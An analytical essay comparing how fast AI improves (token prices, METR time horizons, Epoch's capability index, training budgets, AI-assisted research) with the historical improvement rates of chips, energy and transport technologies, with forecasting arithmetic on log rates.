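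Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but in November 2026 withdrew the August version's result. In the revised paper, the price falls at 0.48 a year in one window and rises at 0.31 and 0.79 in two others. All three intervals include zero, so the data can't show whether tasks got cheaper. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used, from July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

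### Discounts, margins and subsidies

Some of the fall in price could come from sellers accepting less profit. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this by looking separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. The table uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to split the price decline into parts.

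| Source of the decline | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Better algorithms | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| Thinner margins and other differences from open models | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Total log rate | 1.67 | 2.46 |

The third row is the least certain, since the intervals for open models and for all models overlap widely. The figure for chips is also slightly too high, because Gundlach and colleagues treated Epoch AI's older estimate of a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost. Correcting this would move about 0.1 from chips to algorithms.

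A company that sells below cost could cause a larger distortion. If it went from charging twice its costs to charging half of them, its price would fall fourfold, or 1.39 in logs, without any technical progress. Spread over three years, that would add 0.46 a year to the measured rate of decline, which is nearly as much as Zhu's estimate but less than a fifth of Emberson and Roodman's. There are no public cost figures to show how common such subsidies are.

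The investment firm a16z also attributes falling prices partly to thinner margins, and says the decline may slow. Margins can't shrink forever, so the log rates of about 1.5 for open models are probably a better guide to long-run progress than the rates for all models.

Gundlach and colleagues left out models with a price of zero, which they considered promotional. Smaller discounts are harder to exclude. Zhu found that one model had a discounted launch price, a standard price, and separate reseller prices at its release. Posted prices also leave out discounts for large customers, so if those discounts grew, the prices those customers paid fell faster than the index.

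Sellers can charge very different prices for the same model. In *Scout Before You Route* (2026), a study of how to choose between models, providers charged from $0.17 to $0.60 per million output tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. That 3.5-fold difference equals about six months of progress at Emberson and Roodman's rate, or two and a half years at Zhu's. The price of another model, deepseek-v4-flash, roughly doubled during the study.

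### Benchmarks that leak into training

Developers may train a model on a benchmark's questions, by accident or to improve its score. A small, cheap model trained this way can match an expensive one on the test without being as useful, so the measured price of that capability falls faster than the actual price.

Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Of the nine that could be tested, six showed signs consistent with leakage. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the estimated price decline from 0.51 to 0.34 a year under the planned method and from 0.89 to 0.38 under another. A hedonic index depends on how far apart models are on the scale, so errors in those distances can distort the estimated rate even when the ranking is correct.

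Price series based on the cheapest model are more exposed to inflated benchmark scores, because one model can set the price. In Epoch AI's token data, nine of the 21 lines end with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model. If its scores overstated its ability, all nine lines would be too steep. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that companies may optimise models for benchmarks, though this seems unlikely to explain a 725-fold fall.

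### Would the Santa Fe database accept these series?

No AI price series has the ten years of data or the production figures that the Santa Fe rules require, and only some have a constant unit.

| Series | Is the unit constant? | Length of record | Is production known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token at a fixed score | Partly, since tokens per task vary | At most 3 years per score | No |
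| Emberson and Roodman, price per question at a fixed score | Yes, if scores are reliable | About 3 years | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a benchmark run at a fixed score | Yes, if scores are reliable | 19 months | No |
| Zhu, price per token adjusted for capability | Only after statistical adjustment | 18 months | Only for 56 models in 2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cost of running the best model | No | 19 months | No |

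A fixed score is arguably a better unit than the transistor, whose performance has changed, but it stops being useful once every model on sale exceeds it. In Epoch AI's data, the same model was the cheapest at both GPT-3's level and GPT-3.5's level by October 2024, at $0.07. From then on, both series followed the price of the cheapest model available.

The oldest price series, for GPT-3's level of capability, begins in November 2021, so it can't reach ten years before late 2031. Farmer and Lafond accepted some records of eight or nine years, but the AI price series are too short even for that.

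A three-year record also leaves the rate of improvement uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's line relating this rate to volatility implies a volatility of about 1.9 for a technology improving at 2.5 a year. With three yearly changes, the standard error of the rate would be about 1.1. This is only a rough guide, because Farmer and Lafond fitted the line to technologies that improved at no more than 0.84 a year.

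Missing production figures are less of a problem for measuring how fast AI prices fall, but researchers can't test Wright's law on those prices until companies publish how many tokens they sell.

### A range of log rates

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 21 lines | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 2021–2025 | 2.2 to 6.8, median 3.8 |
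| Emberson and Roodman | A question, using the cheapest model at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 2.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | 2025–2026 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Du | Tokens within market tiers | Up to 2026 | 0.45 to 0.63 |

For someone who always uses the cheapest model that can do a given task, a log rate of 1.5 to 2.5 is reasonable. The lower end is better for capabilities that are two years old and for forecasts that assume margins will stop shrinking. For the average posted price of tokens at constant quality, the range is 0.3 to 0.9. The higher rates in Epoch AI's token data mostly describe brief periods after a new capability appeared, so they are unsuitable for forecasts beyond a few months.

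## How fast does AI capability grow, and how much of that is bought with spending?

The longest software tasks that the best AI systems can complete have been doubling in length about every four months, a log rate of about 2.1 per year. That is similar to the rate at which a fixed capability gets cheaper, but it isn't adjusted for cost. Developers have more than doubled their spending on the largest training runs each year, and this growth directly accounts for roughly a quarter of the yearly gain in capability. If budgets stopped growing, capability would probably improve at between a quarter and two-thirds of its recent pace, unless AI systems sped up research enough to make up the difference.

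### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first hire professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average their successful times. They then run an AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time:

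*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times are new to each task, like freelancers.

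In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the window starts:

| Window | Doubling time | Times per year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 17 | 2.8 |
| Later readings | About 4 months | 8 | 2.1 |

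In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Over a two-year window, that reduces the log rate by only about 0.1 per year, so the correction explains little of the difference between doubling times of 89 days and four months. The choice of models and dates probably matters more.

Part of the acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons rose quickly for a given improvement. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because difficulty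 rises steadily beyond 30 minutes.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check couldn't test whether METR had assigned better programmers to the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too.

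### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used in early 2026. Only 31 of the tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and by February METR (2026) considered the set nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it.

If all 31 long tasks take exactly eight hours and *b* is 1, an agent that completes 25 of them has a horizon of about 33 hours, and one that completes 28 has a horizon of about 75 hours. Completing three more tasks therefore more than doubles the estimate. METR added its warning in May 2026, when it published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the chart is little help in measuring growth after that point.

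*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that METR released in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

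### Horizons on real work

AI agents appear less capable in companies' own records than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these records that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasters' estimates of these task lengths, known as 80% horizons, are based on benchmarks and are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

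The 50% horizon seems to have grown much faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same fit gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October.

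This fit is rough because it uses only two task lengths at each date, though its October figure matches Naam's. It suggests that the agents learned to complete many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Researchers may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved.

### A score without a percentage

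Epoch AI's other measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), covers more than software. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, because no single benchmark stays useful for long. Each model gets a capability score, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, which together predict the model's result:

*expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

The constant *a* depends on the benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests, if other models' results link the tests.

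Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. It reported that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, although the early scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and 6 a year for models that don't reason.

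The latest scores are above that trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5 after about 15 months, or 19 points a year. One record is weak evidence of acceleration, since recent leading models' scores have 90% intervals about 6 points wide. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press.

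None of these figures can be turned into a percentage improvement. A rise from 150 to 165 isn't a 10% gain, because Epoch AI could just as well have set its two reference models' scores at 30 and 50. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. If so, we can't infer steady progress from a constant 15 points a year, or acceleration from a rise to 19 points a year.

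Converting points to a log rate therefore requires an extra assumption. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year would be three doublings, or a log rate of 2.1. This rate matches the time horizon's growth rate by construction, so it isn't independent evidence.

Progress can also be measured by how much more computation would have produced the same gain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that leading models gain about 0.6 a year on their capability scale. Dividing that by their slope of 0.168 gives a log rate of 3.6. The same kind of progress can therefore have a rate of 2.1 or 3.6, depending on the conversion.

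### The best system, whatever it costs

The Santa Fe records track the cost of one unit of a product, while METR's horizon and the ECI track the best system available, however much its developer spent. If a company spends ten times as much on a training run using the same chips and methods, it will probably set a new record on both AI measures, even though computation has become no cheaper.

The closest historical comparison is with records that leave out cost, such as the greatest altitude a person has reached. Some of the MIT group's series, such as passengers times speed for aircraft, also leave out cost, but most of those describe products that companies had to sell at a profit.

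Running costs have grown too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The agents' success rates rose alongside heavy spending on running them, which the rates don't measure.

### What growing budgets pay for

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, a log rate of 1.61. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of hardware and energy for the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a log rate of 0.88. They charged each run only for the share of the chips' working life that it used up, so a longer run costs more even on the same machine.

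Subtracting leaves 0.73 a year for cheaper computation. Improvements in chips at a fixed number format account for about 0.40 of that at their current pace. The remaining 0.33 is close to the one-off gain of 0.37 a year from specialised circuits and shorter numbers.

Of the 0.88 growth in budgets, the rising hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers accounts for 0.64. The other 0.24 would then come from longer runs, or runs that use a larger share of each machine.

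| Source of growth in training computation | Log rate | Times per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive machines | 0.64 | 1.9 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 0.24 | 1.3 | 15% |
| Better chips for the money | 0.40 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Shorter numbers and other one-off gains | 0.33 | 1.4 | 20% |
| Total | 1.61 | 5 | 100% |

These shares are approximate because they combine studies of different models and years. If training computation had grown fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the share from budgets would be 63% instead of 55%.

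In Ho and colleagues' formula, growth of 1.61 a year in training computation adds 0.168 × 1.61 = 0.27 to capability, and better algorithms add 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.6 they observed. In a year when the ECI rises by 15 points, better algorithms would contribute about 8 points, larger budgets about 4 and cheaper computation about 3.

By this estimate, larger budgets directly account for a little over a quarter of the growth in capability. The estimate is as uncertain as the slope it relies on, and it probably understates the role of money, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms also require chips. If software progress depended entirely on spending, the share would be much larger.

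### What if budgets stop growing?

Growth in the size of training runs eventually has to slow, even if chip purchases keep growing at the current rate. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training computation grew fivefold a year, its share of new capacity would double every year. A run that used 1% of new capacity today would then grow to need all of it in less than seven years.

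Wright's law can be used to estimate what might happen if budgets stopped growing. If METR's horizon depends only on the cumulative computation that developers have used for training, Sahal's identity implies an exponent of 1.3, because the horizon grows at 2.1 a year and computation at 1.61. Each doubling of cumulative computation then makes the horizon 2.5 times as long. If budgets stayed flat and the one-off hardware gains ended, yearly training computation would grow only as fast as chips improve, at 0.40 a year.

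| Time since budgets stopped growing | Growth of cumulative computation | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 1.61 | 4 months |
| First year | 1.09 | 6 months |
| Second year | 0.69 | 9 months |
| Third year | 0.55 | 12 months |
| Long run | 0.40 | 16 months |

The slowdown takes a few years because even a flat budget adds a lot to a total that has been growing fivefold a year.

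This may be too pessimistic, since time seems to matter as well as cumulative production. If the two contribute equally, as they did on average in American factories during the Second World War, the doubling time would settle at a little over six months. The split of the ECI gives a similar range. With flat budgets, the index would rise by about 10 points a year if software progress were unchanged, and by about 4 if it slowed in proportion to training computation.

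Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, pessimistically assumed that algorithmic progress depends on computation for experiments, so the time horizon grows in proportion to computation. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they concluded that AI would reach month-long tasks years later than the trend implies. The assumption is hard to test because computation and horizons have both grown exponentially.

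*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that larger data centres take longer to build, so investors have to commit money further in advance, before they know whether the previous generation of models will pay for itself.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, improved models cheaply at first because it used a tiny part of the training budget. Once it uses as much as the rest of training, each further tenfold increase is very expensive. He estimates that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from one earlier GPT generation.

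The ECI shows no slowdown of this kind up to November 2026. This is some evidence against an early limit on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test what happens when spending levels off, because spending kept growing.

### Would AI-run research make up for it?

AI systems could offset a slowdown by finding better algorithms faster than people do. With flat budgets, software progress would have to become about 1.7 times as fast to keep the ECI rising by 15 points a year. If the shortage of computation also slowed software progress, AI would have to make that progress about seven times as fast as it would otherwise be.

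The best evidence that this is possible comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. If training computation kept growing at its old pace, the split above implies that software progress became about 2.7 times as fast. That would more than offset flat budgets in the milder case, but would be too little to offset them in the harsher one.

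Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish described as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR saw no significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

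Some of the acceleration may be a one-off jump. Zvi, who finds METR's conclusion convincing, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos, a larger family of models, and no change in the rate afterwards. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data also fit a jump with Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Training a larger model costs more, so such a jump would be partly a result of spending.

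Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. Their view is consistent with METR's finding about training computation, since companies also spend money on experiments, staff and AI agents. It makes the speed-up a poor guide to progress under flat budgets, when agents, experiments and training runs would compete for the same chips.

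OpenAI's figures suggest that agents can't yet do all the research such a world would need from them. In October 2026 they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One pre-training specialist still felt they were better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

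## Does AI belong with computing or with energy and transport?

AI chips improve about as fast as other computing hardware, so they belong with computing. The price of a given AI capability has recently fallen several times faster than the price of chips, and no technology with a long record has sustained that pace. Energy and transport are a poor guide to how fast AI improves, though they may be a better guide to how fast AI changes the rest of the economy.

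The next table gives the main rates on the log scale. Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy, calculated the rates for turbines, corn, cars, lighting and travel in *Moore's Curse*, in IEEE Spectrum. The growth in computing capacity comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, which estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025.

In the last column, "efficiency" means output per unit of something other than money, such as fuel or weight. "Total" means the most that anyone achieved, regardless of cost.

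| Technology | Measure | Years of data | Log rate | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Construction cost per watt | 20 | −0.13 | Unit cost |
| Coal | Price | Over 100 | About 0 | Unit cost |
| Steam turbines | Share of heat turned into electricity | 100 | 0.015 | Efficiency |
| American corn | Yield | About 60 | 0.02 | Efficiency |
| American cars | Miles per gallon | 41 | 0.025 | Efficiency |
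| Indoor lighting | Light per watt | 133 | 0.026 | Efficiency |
| Combustion engines | Watts per kilogram | 106 | 0.06 | Efficiency |
| Intercontinental travel | Speed | 58 | 0.06 | Total |
| Solar modules | Price per watt | 34 | 0.10 | Unit cost |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers times speed | 49 | 0.12 | Total |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 34 | 0.36 | Total |
| AI chips | Performance per dollar | 3 | 0.40 | Unit cost |
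| Transistors | Price | 38 | 0.50 | Unit cost |
| AI tokens, market average | Price, adjusted for quality | 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | Unit cost |
| DNA sequencing, 2001–2013 | Cost per genome | 13 | 0.84 | Unit cost |
| DNA sequencing, 2013–2022 | Cost per genome | 9 | Just under 0.3 | Unit cost |
| AI algorithms (pre-training) | Computation for a fixed result | 11 | 0.7 to 1.1 | Efficiency |
| AI computing capacity | World stock | 1 | 1.10 | Total |
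| AI time horizon, since 2019 | Length of task | 7 | 1.3 | Total |
| AI time horizon, recent | Length of task | About 2 | 2.1 | Total |
| Fixed AI capability | Lowest price | About 3 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Unit cost |

Comparisons are fairest between rows of the same kind. Among unit costs, the price of a fixed AI capability falls three to five times as fast as the price of a transistor did, and 15 to 25 times as fast as the price of solar modules. Among totals, AI's time horizon has recently grown about six times as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. But the fastest AI rows cover the shortest periods, while most of the slow technologies have more than 30 years of data.

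### What the choice does to a forecast

The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so a thousandfold improvement takes 6.9 divided by the log rate, in years.

| Yearly improvement | Log rate | Years to a thousandfold gain | Roughly the pace of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 142 | Engines and travel speed |
| 35% | 0.30 | 23 | Computing hardware in its slower periods |
| Threefold | 1.10 | 6 | AI algorithms |
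| Tenfold | 2.30 | 3 | The price of a fixed AI capability |

Suppose an AI system can do a job today, but at a thousand times the price customers would pay. A forecaster who groups AI with engines would expect customers to start buying in the 2160s. One who groups it with chips would expect this around 2049, and one who extrapolates recent improvement in algorithms would expect it in the early 2030s.

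A forecaster who can't decide between 5%, 35% and a tripling can keep all three as scenarios and give each a probability. Combining them into one average gives a result that depends on what is averaged, because averaging the waiting times gives 57 years and averaging the log rates gives 14 years.

Differences among slow rates also matter a lot. Raising the log rate from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the wait for a thousandfold improvement by 69 years, while raising it from 1.05 to 1.10 saves less than four months.

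### Does AI inherit the speed of chips?

The case for grouping AI with computing is that AI is software, software runs on chips, and chips have improved quickly for decades. The claim about chips is right, since the improvement rate of 0.40 for AI chips is within the range of 0.36 to 0.58 for computing hardware in the Santa Fe data.

But cheaper chips accounted for only 15% to 22% of the fall in AI prices, according to a breakdown by Gundlach and colleagues. Most of the rest came from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* likewise credits new training techniques and better data with making models about three times cheaper to develop each year, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek's changes to the transformer as an example.

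Other software doesn't usually improve that fast. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved at 0.14 a year on large problems, and the rate of improvement in linear programming solvers fell from about 1.0 to 0.12. If the rate for AI's algorithms fell to 0.14 while chips kept improving at 0.40, it would take about 13 years for a dollar to buy a thousand times as much effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods). At recent rates it would take about five.

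There is a model in which AI does inherit the speed of its hardware, at least eventually. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by an algorithmic factor, *A*. They take the growth of *A* from a standard economic model of research:

*yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *E* is the computation that developers spend on experiments, *λ* measures how much experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises. For *A* to grow by a steady percentage, more experiments have to exactly offset the growing difficulty, which gives:

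*growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E*

In this model, algorithms improve steadily only while the computation used for experiments keeps growing, and most of that growth has come from bigger budgets. If companies stopped increasing their spending, the growth rate of the time horizon would eventually fall to about 0.5 a year, almost exactly the rate at which transistors got cheaper. AI would then improve at the pace of an ordinary computing technology, unless AI-run research kept progress faster.

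Theories of what makes technologies improve quickly only partly fit AI. In Basnet and Magee's model, a technology improves slowly if changing one part disturbs the others. Developers can change one component of a neural network fairly easily, but the gains from different changes overlap. Chips also improved by shrinking, whereas AI models mostly improve by getting larger, which costs money. Technologies can also improve faster by borrowing ideas from other fields, as the Wright brothers did when they drew on cycling and bird flight to balance their aircraft. AI borrows a great deal, including graphics processors first designed for video games and text that people wrote for other purposes. These factors make it unsurprising that AI improves faster than engines, but they don't show how much faster.

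### Moore's curse

Smil argues that fast progress in chips has led people to expect the same everywhere else. He calls this "Moore's curse", a phrase he used as early as *Moore's Curse and the Great Energy Delusion* (Smil, 2008). In the early 1970s, promoters of nuclear power predicted that it would replace all of America's coal plants by 2000. Smil expected the move away from fossil fuels to take decades, if it happened at all.

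In the later essay for IEEE Spectrum, he contrasts chips, which improve 46% a year, with energy, food, materials and transport, which mostly improve 1.5% to 3% a year. His 46% comes from a doubling every 18 months, so it is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to annual growth of 59%. Even the 46% rate is about 15 to 30 times the others, more than the "order of magnitude" he claims.

His figures for transport are more believable than the one in the Santa Fe data. The fuel economy of new American cars rose from 13.5 miles per gallon in 1973 to 37 in 2014, a log rate of 0.025, compared with 0.08 in the Santa Fe car series. Intercontinental travel sped up from 35 kilometres an hour by ocean liner in 1900 to 885 in the Boeing 707 in 1958. Airliners have hardly become faster since, so the log rate of 0.06 up to 1958 falls to about 0.03 if the period is extended to 2014.

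Some of the gap comes from what Smil measured. Most of his slow series are efficiencies, and some have a ceiling. A power plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity can improve at most 2.5-fold, while the amount of computation a dollar can buy is much further from any limit. The difference between chips and other technologies is also less sharp than he suggests. In Magee and colleagues' data, fuel cells improved at 0.14 a year and passenger aircraft at 0.12, several times his usual range but well below chips.

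This doesn't show that AI will improve slowly, because a language model doesn't have to move passengers or grow food. Smil's argument applies better to AI's physical inputs, such as buildings and power equipment, and to what people hope AI will do in the physical world. The hopes he doubted included self-driving electric cars, hypersonic aeroplanes, cancer cures tailored to each patient and 3D-printed hearts. Driverless electric taxis now operate in several American cities, but no airline offers hypersonic flights. An AI system might design a better aeroplane quickly, but someone would still have to build, test and certify it.

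### Does adoption set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI will arrive over decades, however fast the models improve. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and companies. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slower where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity, which did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

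This is compatible with every rate in the table, because none of them measures adoption. If the price of an AI service falls a thousandfold in six years but its customers need 20 years to reorganise, the economic effect will also take about 20 years.

Tasks that AI could already do don't always get automated. A comment on Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, quotes the observation that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet writing them still takes up much of people's working days. It offers three explanations: time horizons differ between fields, employers need more than 50% reliability, and the tasks in a job are hard to separate. Only the last is purely about adoption, since the other two concern what the models can do.

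The argument is weakest for AI research itself, where the developer and the customer are the same company. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she had stopped assuming AI would need to automate most of science to transform the world. Automating most of AI development might be enough, because better AI could then automate the other fields, and one field should be easier to automate than all of them. If she is right, slow adoption by hospitals or factories wouldn't slow AI itself much, though it would still delay its effects there.

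Governments could also slow AI down. A commenter on the same post compared AI with nuclear power, human cloning and genetic engineering, and argued that chip factories are easy to regulate because they need investments of several billion dollars. A 20-year delay would make any forecast that ignored regulation badly wrong. Another commenter replied that successful regulation has mostly dealt with technologies that were still undeveloped or had already caused a panic. Regulation is the most plausible way for AI to become like nuclear power, with costs that rise over time, but no trend in the price data points to this yet.

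### Is AI too new to compare?

Long-run averages for other technologies include slow years as well as fast ones, while AI's records start in a boom. In a record that ended in 2013, the rapid improvement in DNA sequencing would have looked almost certain to continue.

How much a forecaster should discount AI's rate for this depends on how much they think technologies can differ. The lowest price of a fixed AI capability has fallen at about 2.5 a year, with a standard error of roughly 1.1 if its volatility follows Farmer and Lafond's line. The five fast technologies in the Santa Fe data average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.18. The usual way to combine two uncertain estimates is to weight each by one over its squared error.

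A forecaster who expects AI to be as similar to those five as they are to each other would give the AI data a weight of 3% and estimate a rate of 0.60. One who thinks a new technology could easily improve much faster or slower, with a standard deviation of 1 around the same average, would give the AI data a weight of 45% and estimate a rate of 1.4. A thousandfold fall in price would take 11.5 years in the first case and under five years in the second.

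Five technologies are too few to show which standard deviation is right, and the 1.1 is only a rough figure. If AI prices fall more steadily than that figure implies, the recent record deserves more weight.

Cotra's 2026 forecast shows how much a projection from a new data series depends on the period used to estimate the trend. In January she predicted that the best AI system would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from five hours and relied mostly on the long-run doubling time of seven months, which by itself gives about 16 hours. The trend since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the 2025 trend alone, a doubling every 3.5 months, gives 54.

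By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She concluded that extrapolating only the previous year would have worked better. For cost records, however, Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories made forecasts more accurate. Recent data should give better forecasts if the underlying rate has changed, but one surprising result is weak evidence of that. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is no higher than the estimate for the previous model.

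Time horizons may also stop being a good measure of AI ability. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide between people, while a project that takes one person a month usually splits into parts. If long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones, an agent that manages 80-hour tasks might handle much larger projects with good record-keeping. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching improvement in ability. She doubts this would fully work, since even dividing up a project requires someone to understand all of it.

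### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's best-known forecast, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, is a good test of these positions because it gave a rate for each input. She used "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain does over a lifetime or the computation evolution needed to produce the brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, and her median date was 2050.

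Earlier forecasters who assumed that AI would follow computing hardware still disagreed by decades, because they also had to guess how much computation AI would need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that AI would match people in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s.

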